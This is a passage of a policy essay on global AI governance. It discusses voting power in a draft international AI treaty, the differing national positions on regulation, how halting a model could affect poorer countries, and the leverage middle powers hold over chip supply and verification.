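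Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every state must have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Under Article XIV of MIRI's draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. Other parties can suggest changes and attend review conferences but have no vote, so the United States and China could rewrite every other member's obligations. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, was asked in July how to give poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible, which is the usual argument for a small council.

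These governments hold different positions. Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, and South Africa wanted an African role in making the rules. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A fairer council might satisfy Barbados or South Africa, but Nigeria and Argentina might object to a halt even if every state had a vote on it.

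A justified halt could also hurt poorer countries. Bradley McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans to spread AI quickly could deepen dependence on a few foreign companies. If a council ordered an American model withdrawn, a hospital in Kinshasa that relied on it would lose access, and the Congolese government would have had no say. A halt order could exempt essential services, or require the developer to provide an older model during the halt.

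Middle powers have more leverage than their share of computing power suggests. Nicolas Miailhe argues in The Korea Times that they could pool researchers, budgets and computers, which would give them a stronger claim to take part in verification. Some also supply equipment that the superpowers can't easily replace. The Netherlands and Germany, for example, could export lithography machines and mirrors only if inspectors get the same access in Virginia as in Inner Mongolia. The United States could threaten them with tariffs in return, so they would probably have to act together.
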